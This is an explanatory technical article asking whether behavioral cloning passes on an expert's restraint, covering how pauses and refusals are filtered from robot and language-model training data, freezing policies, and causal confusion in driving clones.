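# Does behavioral cloning of experts transfer their restraint or only their actions?

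## What is behavioral cloning, and what would it mean to copy an expert's restraint?

Behavioral cloning teaches a machine to act by imitating an expert, who may be a person or another program. The expert performs a task many times while a computer records each situation and what the expert did in it. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that predicts the expert's action from the situation, and this rule, the clone, performs the task in the expert's place. Engineers use the method for robot arms, vehicles and animated characters, mostly where a good numerical score for the task is hard to define or learning by trial and error would be dangerous. Under another name, it is also a standard stage in training language models.

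Experts often do their work by not acting, as when a driver lets a gap in the traffic go by or a pharmacist sends back a prescription that looks wrong. Restraint means leaving an available action undone for a reason. A robot that cannot reach the cup is not showing restraint, because the action isn't available to it, and neither is one that has simply stopped responding, because it has no reason for not acting. Behavioral cloning trains on recorded actions, which don't include the expert's reasons, so it is an open question whether cloning passes restraint on.

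### The cup and the log loss

A robot arm holds a cup of tea and should give it to a person across the table only when that person is ready, which for now means reaching out an open hand. An operator steers the arm by remote control, and a computer stores a snapshot several times a second. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) calls the situation at that instant (the position of the arm, the cup and the person's hand) the state, and the operator's command (move forward, open the gripper or stay still) the action. A demonstration is one recorded run from start to finish. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The robot often has only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, which may leave out things the operator knew.

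Training starts by cutting the demonstrations into separate pairs of situation and action. For each pair the algorithm computes the log loss,

ℓ = −ln π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in situation s. Suppose the person is still reading and the operator kept the arm still. A policy that gave "stay still" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The algorithm nudges the policy's parameters, over and over, so as to lower the average loss across all the pairs. That is the whole method, and it is also the objective for which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives error bounds. When actions are continuous, such as motor speeds, a common substitute is the squared distance between the clone's command and the expert's. Staying still is then just the number zero on a continuous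 scale, and a clone can miss it by a little, many times in a row.

Behavioral cloning dates back to the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van by showing it 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. A few years later, he reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn from a human driver in under five minutes.

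Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to reproduce example responses, is behavioral cloning applied to text. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token in the example. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT as behavior cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls the two "closely related" but gives the same objective, with an expert policy supplying the responses.

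*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, says that the model copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good or what to do when no example matches. As a general law, that is probably too strong. A rule that fits enough varied examples may end up tracking the expert's reason, even though the loss measures only how well the model matches the expert's action.

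### Holding, abstaining and never doing harm

The operator of the cup robot can show restraint in quite different ways, and they do not reach the learner by the same route.

The simplest form is a hold, or no-op, which is a recorded action that changes nothing. While the person reads, the operator keeps the arm still, and at ten snapshots a second, a four-second wait adds forty pairs whose action is "stay still". This form suits behavioral cloning best, since a hold is a label like any other and training can raise its probability directly. But the list of possible actions has to include it. ALVINN's original network had 45 outputs for steering, from sharp left to sharp right, and none for braking, so it could not have learned to stop, however prudently an expert had driven. Pomerleau mentioned stopping for obstacles as a possible extension.

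Every pair counts the same in the average, so the influence of holds depends on what share of the pairs they make up. Pomerleau noted that when a human drove the van down a long straight road, the many near-identical images could make the network forget curves and learn to always steer straight ahead. To prevent this, he kept a varied set of 200 road scenes and replaced mainly those the network already predicted well. A patient operator of the cup robot similarly skews the data toward stillness, and a hurried one toward motion.

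An abstention is a larger form of restraint, in which the operator declines a task, stops it, or hands the decision to someone else. For example, an operator who notices that the cup is cracked puts it down and calls for help. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents, programs that act through software tools. It defines abstention as a calibrated decision to refuse, ask for clarification or withhold a critical action when going ahead would be incorrect, harmful or unjustified by what the agent knows. Halting silently halfway does not count under this definition. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention for robots as "withholding execution" and lists eight kinds of reason for it, most of them everyday ones. For example, someone asks for a rubber duck when there is none in the room, asks for "my favorite drink" when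 several are on the table, or asks the robot to put a keyboard inside a cup.

Abstentions tend to go unrecorded. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the usual robot datasets, each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task. An operator who sees that a cup is cracked and declines to start therefore produces no demonstration. Refusals are easier to record in text, because a refusal is itself a response and can be included in a fine-tuning set like any other answer, provided somebody wrote it and kept it.

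The expert never takes the harmful option. The operator never swings the tea over the person's lap, so no pair in the data has that action as its label. Training still affects that action indirectly, because the probabilities in any one situation add up to one and raising the expert's action lowers all the others. But this lowers the harmless alternatives along with the harmful ones, and it gives no direct guidance about situations outside the recordings. One can try to infer a rule about what is forbidden from what the expert avoided. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem "rather ill-posed" and warns that it typically yields rules forbidding everything the expert did not do. A construction in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) shows that the same demonstrations can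 be equally consistent with a larger set of safe behavior, including options that no expert ever had occasion to use. For example, the operator may avoid passing the cup with the arm's elbow raised because it would spill, or only out of habit.

### Matching the rate and matching the conditions

Suppose the log of the cup task contains 100 decisions. In 80, the person is not ready and the expert keeps holding the cup. In the other 20, the person is ready and the expert hands it over.

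Under a loose standard, the clone succeeds if it holds back as often as the expert, about 80 times in 100. Under a strict standard, it must hold back under the same conditions, so that in every situation s its probability of holding back matches the expert's. Over the same situations, a clone that meets the strict standard also meets the loose one, but a clone can meet the loose standard and fail the strict one. For example, a clone that ignores the person and holds back with probability 0.8 at every moment matches the expert's overall rate. On average, though, it thrusts the cup at the person in 16 of the 80 moments when they are unready and keeps them waiting in 16 of the 20 when they are ready, so it agrees with the expert only 68% of the time. Agreement scores can also mislead, because a clone that never moves agrees 80% of the time.

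The clone that ignores the person has an average log loss of about 0.50, while one that tells ready from unready and gives the right action a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favors the conditional rule, as long as the data contain both kinds of moment and the recorded situations show which is which.

Even then the clone may learn the wrong condition. If everyone in the recordings closed a laptop before reaching for the tea, "wait for the laptop to close" fits the data as well as "wait for the open hand", and new recordings from the same office won't show which rule the clone learned. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in language benchmarks, where gaps in the data let models score well by using simple rules. It proposes that the people who built a dataset make small edits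 to its test items that change the right answer, such as turning the two dogs in a caption into three. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

For the cup, the test is a pair of scenes with the same table, arm and closed laptop. The person's hand is out in one scene and in their lap in the other, so the right response differs. A policy that ignores the hand and holds with probability p gets both scenes right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. The clone with the perfect rate scores 16%, and the motionless one scores zero. Liu and colleagues built 263 such pairs for language-model agents, each differing in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools. The best of the 17 models they tested got both cases right in 59.5% of the pairs.

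Jang and colleagues took the same approach with simulated robots. They kept the starting positions and random seeds fixed and changed only the instruction, so any difference in behavior had to come from the instruction. Researchers looking for abstention inside a model need the same kind of control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on queries that share a template and differ only in the detail that calls for abstaining, because unrelated sets of queries would also differ in topic and style.

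Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that paired tests can show that a model's boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. A clone that passes the hand test might still offer tea to someone who is holding up a palm to refuse it.

The pairs do distinguish between two errors, acting when one should hold back and freezing when one should act. Liu and colleagues call these under-abstention and over-abstention. A general push toward caution reduces the first but increases the second, and a single average can hide both. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Spilling tea is worse than a short wait, but freezing in the middle of a junction does not make a car safer.

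### Covariate shift

A clone can also go wrong because its own actions take it somewhere the expert never went. The difference between the situations in the expert's data and those the clone meets when it acts is called covariate shift. A small error puts the clone in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where its next prediction is less reliable, so errors can compound. Pomerleau recognized this problem early. A human driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data would never show the network how to return there after straying. He used a computer to shift each camera image sideways, creating 14 extra views as if the van were off-center, and worked out the correct steering for each.

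A clone that starts moving too early may not go back to waiting, because the expert's recordings don't show how to recover from that mistake. In the cup recordings, the expert never set off early, so an arm halfway across the table always belongs to a handover already under way. If the clone drifts forward while the person is still reading, the nearest examples all continue toward the person. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, saw a similar problem in a real robot that passes bolts and screwdrivers to someone assembling a small chair. Its demonstrations included waiting, yet the arm sometimes made a false start, drifted into positions outside the training data, and handed over a tool before the person had held out a hand.

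## How does an expert's decision not to act appear in the training data?

The assembly robot that made false starts had at least trained on recordings in which the operator waited, but many robots train on data that contains hardly any waiting. An expert's decisions are filtered several times before training starts, and nearly every filter keeps decisions to move more often than decisions to wait.

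### What gets recorded

A recording of a demonstration usually ends when the task is complete. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, an operator steers the robot through a task with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. In simulation, the recording stops automatically when the robot meets the task's success conditions. On the real robot, the operator stops it when they judge the task complete. Neither rule covers the case where the operator decides that the robot should leave the scene alone. Jang and colleagues pointed out the same gap in robot datasets generally.

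Written instructions can also hide a refusal. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes the data behind a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Each demonstration is labeled with an instruction describing the task the operator completed. Many of these labels were repetitive or meaningless ("lerobot_test", for example), so the team had a vision-language model write new ones based on sample frames and the old label. This is a sensible fix, but a label written to fit what happened can't show that the operator was asked to do something else. If an operator is told to hand over a cup but notices a crack in it and puts it down, the new label may well be "put the cup on the table", which would turn the refusal into a successful demonstration of a different task.

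Operators may also be told not to pause for long. The *MolmoAct2* team collected 34,500 demonstrations on its own two-armed robot under a protocol that capped how long a no-op could last. *Visible Touch* (2026) filtered demonstrations after collection, accepting one only if the operator had closed the gripper at least once and at least five moving steps remained after trimming the idle start. Of 400 demonstrations, 397 passed. In the other three, the operator had paused the robot during a long setup and never moved it, so the rule worked as intended. But it would also have rejected a demonstration in which the operator had good reason to leave the object alone.

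### Failed runs

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open vision-language-action policy whose data preparation many later projects copied. To fine-tune it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the team replayed 2,000 human demonstrations and discarded every one that failed the simulator's success test. This removed 307 demonstrations, or about 15%, including 121 of the 500 in the group with the longest tasks. Most of the discarded demonstrations were probably just clumsy. But the test checks only whether the robot completed the task, so it would also remove a demonstration in which the expert rightly stopped halfway.

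Developers of language-model agents that write software filter their training data in a similar way. The agent tries to fix a bug, and a test suite checks its patch. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes discarding the failed runs and fine-tuning on the rest as standard practice. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used unit tests to filter runs, and *SWE-smith* (2025) trains its student model only on an expert model's runs that resolved the problem. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the expert was an earlier copy of the model itself. The team ran it ten times on the chosen tasks and trained it on the 6,548 runs whose patches passed. After this training, its score on a standard benchmark rose from about 11% to about 20%.

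An agent that replies that the bug report is too vague, or that the requested change would wipe customers' data, submits no patch and fails the tests. Filtering by test results then discards its run along with the botched ones. It isn't clear how many correct refusals this removes. The number may be small, because the tasks in such collections generally have a known fix, so refusing is seldom right. In that case the selection happened earlier, when someone chose only tasks that an agent should carry out.

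Discarding failures has other drawbacks, and some teams avoid it. *Visible Touch* did not filter on success, because reviewing recordings for success had skewed the data toward shorter, "less recoverable" runs. Slinko and colleagues keep the failed runs and have a second language model judge each step. Training ignores the loss on steps judged wrong but leaves them in the context, so that the agent can learn to recover from them. This raised the rate of solved problems by 3.7%, against 2.4% for discarding the failures. An agent trained this way could learn from a correct refusal in a failed run, provided the judging model recognized the refusal as correct.

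### Still frames

A successful run may still include moments when the expert holds still, but the next data-processing step usually deletes them. *OpenVLA* defined a no-op as an action with almost no translation or rotation and no change to the gripper. The team removed all no-ops from the LIBERO data because policies trained with them learned to imitate them and froze indefinitely at certain points during testing.

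The team had run into the same problem with BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot demonstrations. Every demonstration began with an all-zero action, presumably a recording artifact, since operators would not all hesitate at the same point. Dropping that first step fixed most of the freezing. RT-2-X froze for the same reason, but it was a closed model that the team could not retrain. They instead always executed its second most likely action, because the most likely one was often to do nothing. This workaround overrides a do-nothing action whether or not it was correct.

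Filtering out no-ops is still standard. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) both applied *OpenVLA*'s no-op and success filters to LIBERO. *DIVA* (2026) drops steps with negligible movement unless the gripper changes. From DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings from many real places, *MolmoAct2* kept only unbroken stretches of movement lasting at least a second, which left 74,604 runs, all of them successful and "free of significant pauses". *Physical Words* (2026) goes further and discards a whole record if too many of its steps are stationary. This makes tasks that require a lot of waiting more likely to disappear from the data.

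For the cup robot, deleting the holds removes the evidence that distinguishes a careful clone from a reckless one. On the full log of 100 decisions, a careful clone that distinguishes ready people from unready ones has an average log loss of 0.01, while a reckless clone that gives "hand over" a probability of 0.99 whatever the person is doing has a loss of 3.69. Once the 80 holds are removed, both have a loss of 0.01. The filtered data has no example of the operator giving tea to someone who is reading, but it also has no evidence against doing so. The clone's behavior with an unready person then depends on how it extrapolates.

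Deleting idle steps also distorts timing. *SCAP* (2026) treats a step as idle when each of the arm's seven joints turns less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper width changes by less than a tenth of a millimeter. It removes idle steps at the start, in the middle and at the end of a run, however short the pause. The label for each remaining frame is the robot's position in the next remaining frame. If the arm reaches its waiting place at frame 10 and stays there until frame 50, the last frame before the wait leads straight to the frame in which the arm departs, and the forty-frame wait shrinks to a single step. Even if the final frame shows an open hand, the clone's training data doesn't show how long the operator was prepared to wait for it.

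### Pauses in Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, cloned human players of the video game Minecraft and measured the effect of filtering out frames in which the players did nothing. Their model used a virtual keyboard and mouse at 20 frames per second. The human players' most common action was the null action, meaning no keypress or mouse movement, which made up 35% of the total. Early clones often chose it over 95% of the time, so the team deleted those frames from the data.

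The team then compared four treatments: no filter, removing every null action, removing only runs of three or more, and removing only runs of 21 or more. Filtering generally helped, and the clones crafted more of every item the team tracked. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two filters, but the team learned this only after training their largest models and lacked the computing power to retrain them.

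Three frames last 0.15 seconds, so even the best setting drops any pause long enough to be a decision to wait. It keeps only pauses of one or two frames, which are probably gaps between keystrokes. The comparison measured crafting, which takes little patience, so it doesn't show whether the filtered clones were worse at the moments when a good player would have stood still.

Baker and colleagues also found that a clone can stand still without any examples of it. They removed every null action from the training data and trained one version of the model to predict each key separately. It still produced many null actions because it represented each key as an independent choice, and all the keys could come out as "not pressed" at the same moment.

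### The case for deleting them

Engineers have good reasons to distrust frames in which the player does nothing. Baker and colleagues mention that players may be waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions or fetching a glass of water. All three produce the same label, but only the first is clearly a choice about the game.

Equipment causes a lot of the stillness in robot data. openpi's *Training on DROID*, a guide to the public code of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, attributes many of DROID's idle steps partly to the virtual-reality interface that operators used. It reports that filtering the data significantly improved its policies, and all of the company's DROID models use the same idle filter. In *Practice Makes Policies* (2026), a program collected the demonstrations, and the robot stood idle whenever a vision-language model was still computing its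 next move, so a robot trained to copy those pauses would be imitating computing delays. *Spa-Bench* (2026) cut 42,333 frames from before the robot's first movement in 1,176 runs, an average of 36 per run. Startup delays seem the most likely explanation for most of those frames.

Some stillness does carry information, though. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* that very small actions in the data can occur where the robot has to be precise, for example just before it grasps or inserts something. A filter based only on the amount of movement can't distinguish an operator lining up a plug from one whose headset has stalled.

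Whether to filter out pauses should depend on the task. A robot that stacks blocks on an empty table has nothing to wait for, so deleting the pauses probably does no harm. But for a robot that hands tea to people, much of the skill is in the frames that the filter deletes. *Spa-Bench* trimmed almost nothing except the idle start, so pauses in the middle of a run remain. That seems a better default for handovers, though it still isn't safe, because an operator may also have a reason for not starting yet.

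### The arithmetic of rare situations

Some decisions to hold back are missing simply because the occasion for them never came up. Suppose a situation that calls for restraint occurs in a fraction p of demonstrations, independently of one another. A single demonstration lacks it with probability 1 − p, so all n of them lack it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A situation that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 demonstrations, and one that occurs in 0.1% of runs has an 82% chance. Two hundred is a realistic number for a single task on a real robot. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* used between 169 and 284 demonstrations for each of its four real-robot tasks. LIBERO has 50 per task, which raises the chance of missing the 1% situation to about 61%.

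If a situation occurs in a fraction p of runs, a team needs roughly 3/p demonstrations to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. That is about 300 demonstrations for the 1% case and 3,000 for the 0.1% case. Even when the situation is recorded, the model has few examples to learn from. In 200 runs, the 1% situation appears twice on average, and two runs have little influence on a loss averaged over all 200.

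Filtering makes rare situations rarer in the training data. If each of n demonstrations contains a situation with probability p, and a demonstration that contains it passes the filters with probability r, the chance that no example remains is (1 − pr)ⁿ. With 200 demonstrations, if one in ten of those containing a 1% situation passes, the situation becomes as rare as a 0.1% one, and the chance of having no example rises from 13% to 82%. If the filter removes every run or every frame in which the expert held back, r is zero and collecting more data doesn't help.

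A very large dataset is unlikely to miss a situation by chance. A situation with a frequency of 0.1% should appear about 75 times in the 74,604 filtered DROID runs, and the probability that it never appears is practically zero. If it is missing, either selection removed it or the recordings come from places where it doesn't happen. This calculation assumes that the demonstrations are independent, but a thousand runs in one tidy laboratory are far from independent. Even many more runs there might not include a toddler reaching for the cup.

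### Prescriptions that nobody wrote

Medical records have a similar gap. A prescription leaves a dated entry with the name of the drug, but a doctor who considers a drug and decides against it may leave no entry.

Sarraju, Coquet and colleagues (2022), in *Using deep learning-based natural language processing to identify reasons for statin nonuse*, studied 56,530 patients with diseased arteries in Stanford's health system. Guidelines strongly recommend statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, for such patients, but 22,296 had no statin prescription on record. The allergy field listed a statin allergy for 788 of them. For 17,579 of the remaining 21,508 (82%), the clinical notes did not mention statins.

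That left 3,929 patients whose notes did mention statins, and the researchers read the notes of 1,742. Of these patients, 742 were taking a statin despite having no prescription on record. Among the 1,000 who were not, the reasons included muscle side effects (139 patients), the patient's own preference (153) and a doctor's view that the patient's cholesterol was under control or needed another test first (174). That last reason is not valid under current guidelines. A blank prescription field can therefore reflect good judgment, a mistake or a prescription from elsewhere.

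A clone trained on the prescription field could learn roughly how often doctors don't prescribe statins, because patients who weren't prescribed one still have a record. It would have much more trouble learning when and why doctors make that choice. Robot data is usually worse, because the filters also remove the cases where the expert didn't act, so the data no longer shows how often or under what conditions that happened.

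How often records omit the reason for not acting depends on who keeps them and what counts as a reason. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but they can also cause bleeding, so doctors sometimes withhold them. *Thromboprophylaxis for Patients with High-risk Atrial Fibrillation and Flutter* found no documented reason for 39% (88 of 227) of the high-risk patients whom emergency departments sent home without the drugs. *Inadequate oral anticoagulation with warfarin in women with cerebrovascular event* found almost the same share, 356 of 923 patients. By contrast, *Gaps in guideline-recommended anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* reports that in a single integrated health system, only 12.4% of 225 untreated patients had no documented reason. Part of the difference may be that this study counts losing touch with the patient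 as a reason, which can leave a patient untreated without any doctor having decided against the drug.

The reasons that are recorded are mostly in prose. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasons for stopping a drug often appear only in free-text notes. Software can recover some of them. Sarraju and colleagues trained a language model to sort the reasons for not taking statins, and it scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could not recover reasons for the 17,579 patients whose notes never mentioned the subject.

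## When stillness is in the data, does the clone learn when to hold or only to freeze?

A clone trained on recordings that include every wait can still go wrong, because the recordings may show how long the expert held still but not what ended the wait.

### An 84-frame wait

A camera films a robot arm at 30 frames per second. The expert keeps the arm still for 84 frames, or 2.8 seconds, and then moves it. Nothing in the picture changes during the wait, so the training data contain the same observation 85 times, 84 times with the label "hold" and once with the label "move". If the clone gives "move" a probability of p, its total log loss on these pairs is

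−84 ln(1 − p) − ln p,

which is lowest at p = 1/85. A clone without memory can't do better than this. It has a 1.2% chance of moving in every frame, however long it has already waited.

The robot's behavior depends on how the software turns probabilities into actions. If the software samples each action at random according to its probability, the clone holds for 84 frames on average, exactly as long as the expert. But the waits vary widely. About 16% end within half a second, and about 3% last more than ten seconds. If the software always takes the most likely action, the clone never moves, because "hold" has a probability of 98.8% in every frame.

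Many robot policies output a movement command directly, without probabilities. The examples here are 84 zeros and the expert's first movement. Training on squared error pulls the command toward their average, which is 1/85 of that movement, so the arm creeps. Training on absolute error pulls it toward their median, which is zero, so the arm freezes.

The sampling clone meets the loose standard because it holds in 84 of 85 frames, the same rate as the expert, but it has learned nothing about when to go.

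Memory helps if it is long enough. A clone that counts frames could hold 84 times and then move, with almost no loss. One that remembers only the last ten frames sees ten identical pictures for most of the wait, and its best estimate of the probability of moving next rises only from 1/85 to 1/75. Real experts also don't wait for a fixed time. If their waits are spread evenly between 56 and 112 frames, "move" becomes more likely than "hold" only at the very end of that range, so a counting clone that takes the most likely action will wait about as long as the longest wait in the demonstrations. Even a perfect counter learns only a duration, so if the operator was waiting for someone to look up, the clone will move after 2.8 seconds whether or not they have.

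Another common design predicts several future actions at once, called a chunk, and carries out some or all of them before looking again. With chunks of 48 actions, 37 of the 85 chunks that begin at this unchanging picture contain only stillness, and the other 48 each include the departure at a different point. Complete stillness is therefore by far the most common single target, even though most chunks include a departure. With chunks of 100 actions, every target includes the departure, so a clone that carries out a whole chunk should eventually set off.

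### Arms that never start

The figure of 2.8 seconds comes from a real dataset. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) trained four kinds of policy to make a low-cost robot arm pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. Each demonstration began before the operator had moved. These idle openings lasted a median of 2.8 seconds and made up 17.4% of all frames. In testing, each policy had 30 seconds per trial.

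One of the four, Diffusion Policy, produces a chunk of 48 actions by gradually refining random noise. It never started in 106 of 110 trials. Its commands stayed close to the starting pose, so the motors were not at fault. Cowling then cut the idle opening from every demonstration and retrained the policy the same way. The retrained policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials, nine of them with the smallest training set, which had 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150.

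This is good evidence that the idle openings caused most of the freezing, because the demonstrations were otherwise the same. A control model retrained on the untrimmed data and tested alongside the trimmed ones failed to start in 9 of 10 trials. But two other models retrained on untrimmed data, with a slightly different training setting, failed to start in only 8 of 20 trials, so the openings don't always have this effect. Lighting also mattered. Most tests took place in a room about half as bright as in the demonstrations. In brighter light, five of the models trained on untrimmed data started in 16 of 50 trials, up from 2 of 50.

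SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy trained on the untrimmed demonstrations, never started in 94 of 200 trials. When it did start, the median delay was 3.6 seconds, and one start in ten took more than 16 seconds. More demonstrations taught it to handle the ball but not to start reliably. In trials where it moved, success rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200, but with 200 it still failed to start in 19 of 40 trials. Those failures varied widely with the random seed used in training. Four models trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in seed, failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their 10 trials.

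The other two policies, ACT and π0.5, were trained on the same idle openings but started moving in all 610 of their trials. Cowling suggests that chunk length, or how far ahead a policy predicts, explains part of the difference. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the typical opening, so for the first frames of most demonstrations their whole target is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead. The Diffusion Policy paper had argued that predicting sequences protects a clone against idle actions, but this may fail when the pause outlasts the sequence. However, π0.5 never froze, even though it predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA.

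The worked example gives a rough idea of how ACT starts moving. ACT trains on absolute error, so at each step of its chunk it should predict something like the median action. By step 43, just over half of the 85 recorded chunks have started moving, so the prediction does too, after about 1.4 seconds. With 200 demonstrations, ACT's median start time was 1.3 seconds. The close match may be luck, since the real waits varied in length.

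Diffusion Policy's stillness is harder to explain because it samples its actions. A clone with a 1/85 chance of moving at each frame would stay still for a whole 30-second trial only about once in 40,000 tries. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the frames of a real wait are not quite identical. If the arm shifts slightly in the operator's grip before it sets off, the clone can learn that the exact starting pose is always followed by more stillness. Holding still then keeps it in that pose, so it never starts moving.

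The operator was probably just getting ready during those seconds. Nothing about the ball or the basket required waiting, so the arms that froze had not learned restraint, and trimming those seconds did not remove any.

### Pauses before delicate movements

Some pauses are related to the task. Chen and colleagues noted that experts make very small movements just before a difficult maneuver, and they measured how clones reproduce these movements. They trained policies on nine simulated tasks for two robot arms, such as putting a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. They counted a policy as idling when the robot's joints barely moved for longer than a set time.

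Of the main policy's failed runs, 84.9% contained idling. Idling may not have caused all of those failures, since an arm that has dropped the glass may also stop moving. The policy's actions varied only about a sixth as much in idle states as elsewhere, which suggests that it kept predicting the same ineffective action rather than switching between options. A clone that takes the most likely action behaves the same way in the 84-frame wait. The main policy also trained on the equivalent of absolute error, so wherever most of the recorded frames are nearly still, its best prediction is nearly still too.

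Filtering out the small actions and carrying out 40 steps at a time instead of 20 reduced the share of failures with idling to 3.5%, but overall success often fell, even after extensive tuning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the filter removed movements the robot needed for precision. Some of the loss may also have come from the 40-step runs, because the robot observed its surroundings less often. Still, this result is a clearer warning against filtering than the ball experiment, where the idle frames served no purpose.

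Their own remedy, called pause-induced perturbations, leaves the training data alone and intervenes while the robot is running. When the software detects idling, it replaces the policy's command with

a = σ s_now + (1 − σ) s_start,

where s_now is the current position of the joints, s_start is their position at the beginning of the run, and σ is 0.6 in the simulated tasks. This moves the arm part of the way back toward its starting pose. The policy then takes over again from a slightly different place, where it may predict something more useful. Success rose by 4.4 percentage points on average in simulation, and by almost 10 on a task with a bowl of fruit. On a real robot hand that plugs in a connector, it rose by 15 to 35 points, which is three to seven more successes in 20 trials.

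The connector policy's demonstrations contained no pauses. They came from a program that had learned the task in simulation, yet the policy idled in 90% of its failures. Chen and colleagues attribute the idling to differences between the simulator and the real world, and to details the robot couldn't make out. A clone's idling is therefore not necessarily copied from its expert.

The detector measures only movement, so it would also react to a robot that is right to wait. If the cup robot is holding tea while the person reads, the software would nudge the arm backward. The nudge may be harmless, but the same work also uses idling in further training, which lowers the probability of actions that led to idling in failed runs. Adding this step raised average success by about 3%. If the person never took the cup, the run would count as a failure, and this training would make the robot less likely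 to wait next time.

Clones also pick up differences between operators. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, compared policies trained on two experienced operators with policies trained on two inexperienced ones, in a simulated task where a robot places a square nut on a rod. With 100 demonstrations, the policies trained on inexperienced operators spent 22% of their time in pauses of at least half a second, compared with 8% for those trained on experienced operators. The operators themselves paused less, on average roughly 8% of the time for the inexperienced pair and 3.5% for the experienced pair. The clones' figures are not quite comparable with the operators', because they include failed runs of up to 100 seconds, in which a stuck arm can sit still for a long time. But the two groups of policies failed about equally often (48% and 43% of runs),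 so failures alone probably don't explain why one group paused so much more.

The inexperienced operators were mostly slower throughout, so it would be a stretch to call them cautious. Their demonstrations took 1.93 times as long as those of experienced operators, and still 1.81 times as long with the near-motionless steps left out. Their clones were slow as well. Within 25 seconds, those clones succeeded in 35% of runs, against 55% for the clones of experienced operators. Within 100 seconds, the rates were closer, at 52% and 57%. Additional data had no consistent effect on the clones' pausing. Going from 24 to 100 demonstrations raised it from 16% to 22% on the nut task, but going from 26 to 100 on a task with a can lowered it from 18% to 8%.

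### Cars that stay stopped

A driver who stops at a red light shows restraint for a reason that is visible on camera, so driving is a better test of whether a clone can learn the right condition for stopping. The most informative experiments, from 2019 to 2023, used a simulator and fairly small networks, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how today's self-driving cars behave.

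Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, cloned a program that drove through a simulated town and had access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. The clone received a single camera image, its own speed and a route instruction such as "take the next right". It often stopped for too long and had trouble setting off again. In the recordings, a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the clone learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

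Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, and pulls away as soon as the light turns green. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in 300 of the 301 frames, and "go when the light is green" is right in all of them. Training favors the correct rule, but only one frame per stop distinguishes the two. The network also receives the car's speed directly as a single number, whereas the traffic light is a small patch in an image.

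More data of the same kind didn't help. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the trials that failed because the car had stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures grew with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most scenarios. They explain that additional hours consist mostly of common, simple behavior, so variety grows more slowly than the amount of data.

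### Causal confusion

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a clone mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recordings well, because in most braking frames the driver was already braking a moment earlier. On the road, however, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone has no cue to start. A clone trained with the dashboard hidden has to attend to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

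*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same example as one of common cause. A hazard on the road leads to both the braking and the light, so the two occur together even though the light doesn't make anyone brake.

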